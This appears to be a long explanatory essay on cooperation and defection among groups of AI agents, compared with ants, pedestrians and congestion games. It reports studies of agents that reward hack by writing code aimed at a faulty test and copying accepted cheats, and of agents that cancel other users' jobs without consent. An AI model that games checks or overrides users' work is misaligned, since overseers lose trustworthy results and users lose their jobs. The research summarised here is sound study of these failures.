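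*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) also simulated a shared resource, but in one set of its simulations the competitive agents did not appear to help. An all-altruistic population had an average welfare of 220.5, compared with 206.4 for a balanced mix of types and 195.4 for a population without altruists. The margins of error overlap, so the order could be due to chance.

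Cooperation seems to survive selection better when agents meet in pairs. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a bias towards cooperation persisted among 12 strategies playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Willis and colleagues, but does not determine whether the number of agents or the selection method explains the difference. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the same kind of game while their prompts evolved. Cooperation lasted over 100 generations, though its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected.

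One likely reason is that an agent in a pair knows who defected and can defect in return. In the anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues studied, an agent could punish a defector only by withdrawing from everyone. Systems in which agents can identify each other may therefore be less prone to collapse than the figures for groups of 64 suggest.

### Prompts, models and scale

All of these games are much simpler than the work that companies give to AI agents. Each agent has two or three possible moves, and in the two main studies it can't talk to the others or agree on who should contribute. Even a brief exchange of messages might let a group assign exactly the number of contributors it needs. Willis and colleagues also leave out reasons users might not copy each other's set-ups, such as brand loyalty or the trouble of switching.

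Individual models' behaviour in the catastrophe game depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt. One rewording cut Grok's average payment from 35.1 units to 20.6, which removed nearly all of its waste. Removing the original prompt's two hints at an equal split took Qwen from never reaching the target to always reaching it, but Qwen paid so much that its expected payoff fell from 10.8 units to 5.2. A designer who rewords a prompt could easily turn a shortage of contributions into a surplus and mistake the higher success rate for an improvement.

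Neither study used the strongest models available in 2026. Better models might judge more accurately how much a group needs, but they wouldn't necessarily cooperate more. Huynh and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to reason at length free-ride more in public goods games. A group of such agents might waste less but be more likely to fall short of what it needs.

A designer also can't predict how a large group will behave by testing six agents and scaling up the result. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size. Group size also mattered for Gemini's programs in the common-pool game. They did well in groups of four at every mix of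 collective and selfish programs, but in groups of 64 even the all-collective groups reached only half of the attainable range.

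## Crowding: ants, drivers and AI agents sharing limited capacity

In a threshold game, surplus contributors waste only their own effort. When agents share a tunnel, a road or a server, each extra agent can also get in the way of the others.

Suppose the shared search index can answer up to 60 large queries a minute but fails completely if it gets more. Each of the 100 assistants tries to avoid overloading it by checking the log of the previous minute. If the log shows no traffic, they all send a query, and none of them gets an answer. The log then shows an overload, so they all hold back and the index sits idle. This cycle repeats, so the index never answers a query.

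This is a version of the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. People decide separately whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, point out that the danger comes from agents reasoning in similar ways from the same history, and so all moving together, rather than from agents following the same policy.

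The assistants could all safely follow the same policy if it were random. If each flips a coin every minute to decide whether to send a query, about 50 queries arrive, and more than 60 arrive in fewer than 2% of minutes. The index then answers about 49 queries a minute on average. A rota could raise that to 60, and neither solution needs a selfish assistant.

### Fire ants in a narrow tunnel

Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018), in *Collective clog control*, marked fire ants in different colours and put them in groups of 30 in containers of damp glass beads. Each group dug a single tunnel about two ants wide. A few ants did most of the digging. A quarter never entered the tunnel, according to Scientific American, and others went in but left without digging.

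In a separate test with three colonies, the researchers let each group dig for three hours and then removed the five most active ants, which had accounted for 74% of the sightings in the tunnel. The remaining 25 dug about as fast as the full group had. A new top five accounted for 74% of sightings, though those five ants had made up about 10% before the removal. A fire ant counts as a defector while it is idle because it is withholding its labour, but these ants were also a reserve, like the idle *Myrmica* workers.

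Aguilar and colleagues simulated ants in a tunnel to see how idleness affected traffic. Small groups dug fastest when no ant rested. In larger groups where no ant rested, ants going down ran into ants coming up, and the clogs slowed the digging. When the simulated ants shared the work as unequally as real ants do, large groups kept digging quickly because most of their members were outside the tunnel at any time. Physics Today's *Ants know the secret to avoiding traffic jams* reports that wider tunnels lowered performance in the simulations.

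In these simulations, the ants with equal workloads also never rested, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dividing the work unequally from the effect of having fewer ants in the tunnel at once. A simpler model in the same study, with a single-lane tunnel, suggests that both matter. When every ant is equally eager to enter, digging is fastest at a moderate level of eagerness, so identical ants can reduce clogging by all resting more. But digging is fastest overall when one ant does all of it and goes back in as soon as it comes out.

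The researchers also built robots that dug in a tunnel wide enough for two. When all the robots went straight back in after each load, adding a fourth robot caused more clogs and sharply increased energy use. Giving the robots unequal chances of going back in, based on the ants' workloads, reduced both crowding and energy use. The experiment was small, with at most four robots and three trials of each set-up.

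### Pedestrians who ignore the rule

*Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (Baek, Minnhagen and colleagues, 2009) simulates a crowd in which some members, unlike the idle ants, break a rule. Half of the crowd walks up a road and half walks down it, starting from random positions. When someone is in the way, rule-followers try to step to the right, while rule-ignorers step left or right at random. The crowd eventually either sorts itself into lanes and walks freely or jams completely.

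A crowd in which everyone followed the rule was less likely to jam than one in which everyone ignored it, but the risk of jamming was lowest when a minority ignored it. On the larger of two simulated roads, a crowd with 60% followers could get denser before it jammed than a crowd with 90% followers.

This advantage wouldn't appear if only two people met. Two followers who meet head-on always avoid each other, while a follower and an ignorer collide half the time. But in a crowd, followers going up drift towards one side of the road and followers going down towards the other. They meet in the middle and form long, narrow trains, which can start a jam, and ignorers break up these trains.

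The ignorers break the rule, but they don't take anything from the followers or leave them with extra work. They help because their steps are random, so a rule with some randomness built in might work just as well. Baek and colleagues didn't test this, since each of their walkers either always followed the rule or always ignored it. They also tried a milder rule, which applied only to followers on the wrong side of the road. With that rule, the best share of followers was even lower, so changing the rule doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of having some walkers ignore it.

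The result may not apply to drivers. Baek and colleagues note that pedestrians jam because they run into people coming the other way, while cars can jam even when they are all going the same way, because drivers react late. *Drivers' skills and behavior vs. traffic at intersections* (2021) models cars at intersections and finds that non-compliant drivers make traffic worse.

### When altruistic drivers slow everyone down

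Mathematicians study traffic with congestion games, in which the delay on each road depends on how many drivers use it. A selfish driver takes the quickest route, while an altruistic driver also counts the time they add to other people's journeys. If there are very many drivers and all are altruistic, total travel time is as low as it can be. But Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that traffic can be slower when half the drivers are altruistic than when none are.

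A small network adapted from Brown's proof shows how. Half of the vehicles are cars and half are vans, and three roads lead to their destination. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The tunnel always takes 11 but is too low for vans. Travel time on the high street is proportional to the number of vehicles using it, so it takes 20 minutes if they all do and 10 if half do.

| Who is altruistic | Vans take | Cars take | Average |
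|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 min | 11 min | 11 min |
| Vans only | 20 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| Cars only | 10 min | 11 min | 10.5 min |
| Everybody | 10 min | 11 min | 10.5 min |

If nobody is altruistic, the vans take the high street, and a few cars join them until it is as slow as the tunnel. Altruistic van drivers see that with half the traffic on the high street, one more vehicle would spend 10 minutes there and add a total of 10 minutes to the other journeys. They therefore take the ring road. The cars all move to the high street, leaving the tunnel empty. Each van loses nine minutes, and each car saves only one.

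The van drivers' mistake is to treat the car drivers' routes as fixed. If the car drivers are altruistic instead of the van drivers, all the cars take the tunnel, and the average is as low as it would be if everyone were altruistic. So the same share of altruists can give the best or the worst result, depending on which drivers are altruistic. If the car drivers can't be persuaded to be altruistic, the van drivers should be selfish too, but this doesn't mean that the best mix needs selfish drivers.

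Brown proves that when delays rise in proportion to traffic, a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can have journeys up to 50% longer than if all were selfish, on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The possible harm is greatest when the two groups are equal in size, and it grows if delays rise more steeply. Brown and Marden had shown earlier that altruists never make traffic worse on the simplest networks, where every driver can choose among the same parallel roads. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for the general conditions under which altruists are certain to help.

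Altruism can also backfire in games with a limited number of players, each large enough to affect the traffic. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) compares the worst stable outcome with the best possible one. When delays rise in proportion to traffic, the total delay in a stable outcome can reach 2.5 times the minimum if all players are selfish, and 3 times if they all care only about the total. Altruists can get stuck in an arrangement that no single player can improve, even though several could by moving together.

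These figures describe the worst stable outcome, not the usual one, and for complete altruists the best possible arrangement is also stable. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, also found that altruism made the worst case worse in congestion games generally. But in simpler games where each player picks one resource from the same list, their upper bound on the worst-case loss fell as altruism rose.

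### Malicious drivers who speed up the rest

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (*Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, 2008) found a network in which drivers who try to delay the others shorten the others' journeys instead. Most drivers cross a town by an entry road, one of two side streets and an exit road. With all the traffic, each of these three stages takes 10 minutes, and each gets faster as traffic falls. Two bypasses always take 20 minutes each. One replaces the entry road and side street, and the other replaces the side street and exit road.

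If every driver is selfish, the journey takes 30 minutes. If a tenth of them turn malicious, they do the most damage by driving along both side streets. This slows the side streets enough to push some of the selfish drivers onto the bypasses, which relieves the entry and exit roads. The table uses the simplest version of the network, in which delays rise in proportion to traffic, and includes two other things the same tenth of drivers could do.

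| What a tenth of the drivers do | Average for the other nine-tenths | Average for everyone on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive selfishly | 30 min | 30 min |
| Drive maliciously | 29.7 min | 30.7 min |
| Take the bypasses, half on each | 28 min | 28.2 min |
| Stay at home | 27 min | 27 min |

The malicious drivers save each of the others about 20 seconds but spend 40 minutes on the road themselves, so the average travel time for all drivers rises. Sending the same number of drivers round the bypasses instead saves each of the others two minutes. The drivers on the bypasses take 29.5 minutes, which is also less than when everyone was selfish.

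However, they could save another minute and a half by driving through the town, so this arrangement needs someone who can control where they go. *Fear in Mediation* examines mediators who can only recommend actions to selfish players. It proves that no such mediator can improve on the best stable outcome in the games Babaioff and colleagues studied, although one can in a variant of the El Farol game.

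Malicious drivers can also do far more harm than good. In another network that Babaioff and colleagues describe, malicious drivers can take a route that runs along all five roads the other drivers use. If delays rise in proportion to traffic, making 1% of drivers malicious lengthens everyone else's journey by about 4%.

### AI agents choosing between two servers

AI agents are especially likely to crowd, since many may run on the same model and read the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish before a deadline and a choice between two simulated servers. In one test, server A could complete six jobs a round and server B two, so the servers could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds.

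The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose server A. The ten that A turned away all switched to server B, and then the eight still waiting all went back to A. They needed four rounds, twice as many as necessary. When the researchers hid the request counts, the agents finished sooner.

In the main experiment, server A had failed and recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. Nine jobs remained, with one round left before the deadline. A could complete six of them and server B two. The researchers showed the agents a record of a job that A had just completed. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent then chose A, so six jobs were done instead of the possible eight. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most of its requests to B and did worse.

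The agents were told to complete their own jobs, but the loss came from choosing alike rather than from selfishness. If eight agents choose A, a selfish ninth would choose B, where it is certain to be served, over A, where its chance is two-thirds. Self-interested agents who knew the capacities and the number of competitors would each choose A with a probability of 81% and complete 7.29 jobs on average. That is about 0.1 fewer than the 7.40 they would average at 74%, the best probability for the group. When all the agents choose A, they complete 1.4 fewer than that best average.

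Telling the agents how many competitors they had didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others they got different ones.

| Model | Jobs done without numbers | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
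|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Both conditions used the same set of numbers, grouped differently. Sol chose server A 160 times out of 216 when agents in a group shared a number and 158 times when they didn't. The overall split between servers barely changed, so the whole gain came from having agents in the same group choose different servers. In an earlier test, Sol had tended to choose B only when its number was high, so a group that shared a high number could move to B together, which was worse than having no number at all.

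Haiku's agents did not use the numbers until they had a rule for doing so. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule, which told agents with low numbers to use B and let the others choose, raised Haiku's result from 6 jobs to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's agents with higher numbers also chose B.

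Crowding onto one server is sometimes harmless. With six jobs left instead of nine, or one more round before the deadline, A alone can finish everything. Haiku's agents still all chose A in these versions and lost nothing by doing so.

### When diverse agents overload a resource

The server experiment suggests that differences between agents help, but Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that they can also do harm. Seven agents running very small, old language models decided each round whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was enough room or held back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

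Groups that combined different models with learning from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group did when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but hardly ever overloaded it when there was room for more than about 60%.

Johnson describes the simplest group as identical models, but its members choose by independent coin flips, with the odds set to match the capacity. Its success is therefore evidence for randomisation, not for using identical models. When capacity was scarce, the worst group was seven identical agents that learned, because they could all end up making the same choice.

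Agents that learned and could sense each other usually split into two opposing factions of three, with one agent on its own. If the resource has room for only two agents, a faction of three overloads it whenever its members act together. I calculate from Johnson's description that agents deciding by coin flip would overload the resource in about 32% of rounds.

With room for four, one faction and the single agent fit together, which is why the results improve at about that point. With more room, these groups still send only three or four agents at a time and leave places empty. Agents that decide by coin flip fill more of the places, but with room for five they overload the resource in about 36% of rounds. A low rate of overload can therefore mean that capacity goes unused.

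More capable models don't necessarily do better. Mori and Johnson tested groups of three or four agents running on larger commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on smaller ones. The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Other settings also varied between the runs, so model size may not explain the gap. Both did much worse than matched coin flips, which would have overloaded the resource in 26% to 31% of rounds.

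### Defection or difference

In the server experiment, an agent that moves from the crowded server to the empty one improves its own chances and the group's output. Nobody else has to do its work, so the gain did not come from defection. The fire ants did withhold work, but the benefit came from keeping the tunnel clear. Simon Garnier, who studies collective behaviour, told the Concord Monitor that selective idleness might help other groups too, as long as their members share a common goal.

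A designer can produce this kind of idleness without any defectors. In the single-lane model, Aguilar and colleagues gave all the ants the same learning rule. Ants became more likely to enter the tunnel again after reaching its end, and less likely after having to turn back. About half of the ants ended up working while the others stayed idle, however likely they had all been to enter at the start.

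The pedestrian example is the best case for tolerating rule-breakers, because nobody has shown that a better rule would work as well as tolerating them. In the routing examples, selfish or malicious drivers helped only compared with a poor arrangement, and sending drivers down the right roads worked better.

Randomisation is the easier remedy when agents can't communicate, but it leaves some capacity unused. With nine jobs and two servers, independent random choices complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, while sending seven agents to A and two to B always completes eight. Even selfish agents would keep to that assignment, because none would gain by switching. An agent at A has a six-in-seven chance of being served, which would fall to two in three if it moved to B, and an agent at B is already certain of being served. But the drivers on the bypasses would gain by leaving them, so their assignment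 would last only if somebody enforced it.

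## How defection spreads among AI agents

An operator who tolerates ten idle assistants out of 100 is assuming that the number won't grow to 30 by next week. It might, because users copy the set-ups that earn more. Agents that share a workspace can also copy each other directly. They read each other's code, plans and messages, so a behaviour can spread in the middle of a job, before anyone has compared earnings.

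*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how easily defection spreads. Vaid registered the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and not to write code aimed at particular tests. They could pass every test only by writing such code.

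Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In most experiments, an automatic check had marked each submission as accepted if its code passed the tests and rejected if it didn't.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| In a team, after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
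| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

These rates are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models copied cheats too. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it, reporting the faulty test every time.

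Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating could also start without one. In teams that began with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record didn't get the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

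### Accepted and rejected cheats

Vaid tested whether acceptance drives the copying by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, 68% still copied it.

An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. That is far below 94%, but it's hard to say how much harm the rejected cheats did. Agents with an empty record cheated 6% of the time, or 44% if the instructions said that passing code would be accepted. Seeing a rejected cheat made agents much more likely to cheat if 6% is the fairer baseline, but no more likely if 44% is.

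Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label matters. The cheat also shows them how to pass a test that no honest code can pass, which would explain why many copied it regardless of the label. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, though it gave agents neither permission nor a method.

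Honest agents could prevent much of the copying by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the cheat had no label, one warning cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid built 12 networks, each with 256 agents that could see six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the next round to 30% three rounds later, or to only 12% if planted honest agents posted warnings. The gap in cheating between agents with and without a cheating neighbour is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random. Anything else that made cheating more common in part of a network would also widen the gap.

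When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. In a separate experiment, agents solved two problems within one conversation, and 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 7 points (39% against 32%). Starting each job with a fresh agent may therefore prevent most of this effect from carrying over.

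### When a few cheats die out

Vaid's problems favour cheats because honest code can never pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out what happens when it can. Suppose each agent looks at k passing submissions from the previous round, and a small share x of these are cheats. About kx of the agents will see one. If each of those copies it with probability θ, and agents that see no cheat write honest passing code with probability u, the share of cheats among the next round's passing work is roughly

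(kθ/u)x.

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the factor in brackets is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, so cheats die out. If agents solve only 40% honestly, the factor is 1.25 and cheats spread, even though no agent has become more willing to cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained small models until they often passed a weak automatic check without solving the task, then gave their passing code to untrained agents as examples. Each group's code then became the examples for the next group. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original source had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating grew as the code picked up more persuasive comments justifying it.

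The ranking of models was very different from Vaid's. With ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its submissions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Vaid tested different versions, but an operator can't tell from a model's developer whether the model will copy.

Even if the number of cheating agents stays fixed, they may end up doing more of the work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues had AI orchestrators assign tasks based on each agent's past results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an otherwise identical honest one, because its code kept passing the check. Separate AI verifiers that examined the code greatly reduced the number of cheats that got through, but they also rejected some genuine solutions.

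### Withholding a contribution is different

All this cheating broke a rule or got around a check, but an assistant that skips upkeep on the shared index may do neither. An agent that cheats shows other agents a technique and, if the system accepts the cheating, gives them a reason to think the rule doesn't matter. Skipping upkeep requires no technique, and an agent that nobody told to help doesn't need permission to stop.

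A helper that leaves the index can also change the value of everyone else's help, whereas a teammate that cheats on its own problem doesn't change the value of others' honest solutions. Vaid's results show that agents take cues from each other's behaviour, but the 94% figure is weak evidence of how many would stop contributing after seeing an idle peer. It is a better guide if the operator has ordered every assistant to help, because an idle assistant is then breaking a rule too.

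The few direct tests of withheld contributions disagree. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten agents play several games for 20 rounds. Every agent got an anonymous summary of the group's last result, and some could also see what particular peers had done. In a public goods game, the group did best when no agent could see individual peers' actions. Agents mostly imitated low contributions, so they gave less when they saw more of each other's actions.

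In a threshold game, the group's total score was 3,628 when agents saw no peers and 2,793 when everyone saw everyone, though it didn't fall steadily in between. Agents tended to imitate their peers in this game too, instead of making up for a shortfall. They moved away from their peers' choices only in a crowding game. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen2.5 7B.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, found that visibility had the opposite effect. They ran 108 public goods games, each with ten agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3. Contributions started at about 55% of each agent's wealth and fell by about three percentage points a round in the baseline condition. Publishing what each agent gave, instead of just the average, roughly cancelled the decline, as did including one scripted agent that always gave everything. However,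 agents that had played alongside such a contributor were no more generous afterwards in a single game with strangers.

Experiments with people are a poor guide to how free-riding develops among agents, whose contributions don't necessarily change over time as people's do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 11 open models in a public goods game in which people usually give less as the rounds go by. In the first round, eight of the models gave about as much as people do, but by the end none of them matched the human level.

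### One uncooperative agent among four

A tolerated defector can ruin a group even if nobody copies it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put one uncooperative agent into groups of four that shared a resource such as a fishery. This agent followed a plan based on one of six strategies, including open greed, deception, threats and panic buying. The agents talked before each harvest, and the game ended after 12 rounds or when the resource ran out.

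With GPT-4.1 Mini, cooperative groups always lasted all 12 rounds, while groups with an uncooperative member lasted 5.2 on average and never reached the end. The average harvest per agent fell from 120 units to 48. Openly greedy agents were among the quickest to destroy the resource, while deceptive ones took longer. Results for other models were less clear, partly because their groups were failing even without an uncooperative member. Groups running on Mistral 7B collapsed after about one round in both cases.

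Kulshreshtha and colleagues scripted the defection, so the study measures the damage from defection, not how it spreads. The other agents may have changed their behavior too. If only one agent in four had overfished, at most a quarter of the harvests should have exceeded the sustainable level, but with GPT-4.1 Mini 34% did. The others may have joined in, or they may have kept taking the same amount while the sustainable level fell with the stock.

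An operator therefore has to keep fixed both the number of defectors and how much each one can withhold or take. Ten assistants that skip upkeep withhold ten units in total, however long they do it, but there is no such limit on a single agent that can take as much as it likes from a shared stock.

### Jobs that nobody takes on

Defection can also appear in many agents at once, without any agent setting an example. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but catching 95% of the cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per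 patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with two other models. The teams did better on the budget because treating fewer people costs less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

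Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's performance. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

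Testing the finished program resembles the volunteer's dilemma, since one agent can do it for the whole team. No agent did, but the coders may not have been shirking. The manager had assigned each of them one part of the program, and users often want agents to stick to their assigned part.

The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the coders review each other's work.

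In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different users, as the assistants on the shared index do. They compared one agent serving everybody with a team that had a separate agent for each user, using 77 scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. Separate agents did worse overall in all four.

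With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. Many team members never did anything. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, so the larger teams had fewer active members in total, about 1.6 instead of 2.6.

Most of this isn't free-riding, because an agent that never starts its user's jobs uses none of the shared budget and lets down its own user. The single agent also did better than the teams partly because it saw every request and could rank them by importance. Adding a team lead always helped in this setting. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

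Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because some of the cancelled jobs mattered less. The total score doesn't measure the effect on the users whose jobs were cancelled.

### What would keep a tolerated share stable

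The share of defectors will stay near a chosen level if the advantage of defecting shrinks as more agents defect. Under imitation, this doesn't happen with the shared index, because an idle assistant always earns one unit more than a helper. The operator could change this by charging each idler 0.025 units for every idler in the population. With 20 idlers the charge is 0.5, so idlers still earn more than helpers and more users switch to idling. With 60 it is 1.5, so users switch back to helping. The number of idlers settles at 40, where the charge equals the one-unit advantage, and this leaves ten more helpers than the index needs.

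Whether this is worth doing depends on what happens to the charge. If the operator charges idlers by slowing down their work, every assistant ends up with 2 units, the same as if all 100 helped. If the operator collects the charge and divides it equally among the assistants, each gets 2.4 units.

None of these studies tried a penalty that rises with the number of defectors. The nearest evidence is about fixed penalties. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose suppliers for a company under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which were much more expensive. When the prompt only said that certification was required, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, no more than the company would save by breaking the rule, compliance fell to 34%. With a larger fine and likely audits,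 compliance returned to 100%. A penalty that rises from zero is small while there are few defectors, so announcing one could encourage defection at first. This is harmless while defection is below the target, provided the penalty then rises fast enough.

Agents might also limit defection by helping more when others stop. Some models adjust to their group, like the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that gave less when Grok gave more in the catastrophe game. But the agents Ilami and Heydari studied imitated their peers even in the threshold game, where helping more when others stopped could have benefited them.

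Researchers have tested limited visibility more directly, with the conflicting results described above. Agents that can't see or message each other also can't share warnings or useful facts. In the study by Paliskara and colleagues, cutting off messages lowered the Opus 5 teams' result on the computing budget from 30% of the optimum to 7%, but in the clinic, where agents could still read shared notes, it raised their success from 70% to 81%. An operator could try letting agents exchange warnings without showing them who has contributed, but these studies didn't test that combination.

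Removing signals of approval has the clearest support as a way to limit the spread of defection, though only when defection means breaking rules. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the remaining copying. News of punishment can also reduce rule-breaking. When Okamoto and colleagues told agents that another company had been fined, compliance rose from 8% to 92% with Grok 4.1 Fast. When defection means withholding contributions, a message that the group has reached its target might act as approval, since agents that held back could conclude that they did no harm, but the experiments on contributions didn't isolate that effect.

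These experiments also don't show at what level the share of defectors would settle. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds, and cheating on the first problem was still rising at the end. A proper test would start with a tolerated number of idle agents, run until that number stopped changing, then add a few more idle agents to check whether the number returned to the same level.

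## Choosing a target for defection in a system of AI agents

Nobody knows yet where the share of defectors among real AI agents would settle, but an operator still has to decide what to aim for. It could try to eliminate defection, tolerate a certain share of defectors, or write a rule that openly excuses some agents. It could also set no target for cooperation and maximise welfare instead.

Suppose the 100 assistants' shared index now needs 60 contributions an hour. As before, each assistant gets 2 units if the index works, and one that does upkeep gives up 1 unit. But each attempt at upkeep now has a 5% chance of failing, such as from a crash, and the assistant loses its unit even if the attempt fails.

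| Assistants assigned to upkeep | Chance of at least 60 contributions | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 60 | 5% | 49 |
| 64 | 78% | 193 |
| 66 | 95% | 225 |
| 68 | 99.3% | 231 |
| 70 | 99.9% | 230 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 200 |

If the operator assigns exactly 60 assistants, all of them have to succeed, which has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of happening. The group would do better if nobody tried. With 68 assigned, the index can tolerate eight failures, and an average of 3.4 assistants will fail. Assigning the other 32 uses 32 more units but raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point, which is worth about 1.3 units.

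The best number of assistants to assign hardly depends on how valuable the index is. If the index were worth ten times as much, the operator should assign 70 instead of 68.

### No defection

If everyone contributes, the total is 31 units below the best, but the operator doesn't need to know how many contributions the index requires. If the true number is 90 instead of 60, 100 contributors will still reach it 99% of the time, while 68 contributors never will. The operator can also treat any idle assistant as a fault to investigate.

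Some researchers want AI systems to be cooperative for broader reasons. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that cooperating AIs should be better at joining forces to restrain a power-seeking one. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) propose that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to raise welfare. They argue mainly that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to others is only a side effect. Agents may also get better at coercing each other, but the researchers expect these gains to largely cancel out if all agents improve together.

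They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller, rivalrous ones in evolution and history. This is weaker evidence, because a group can win by harming its neighbours.

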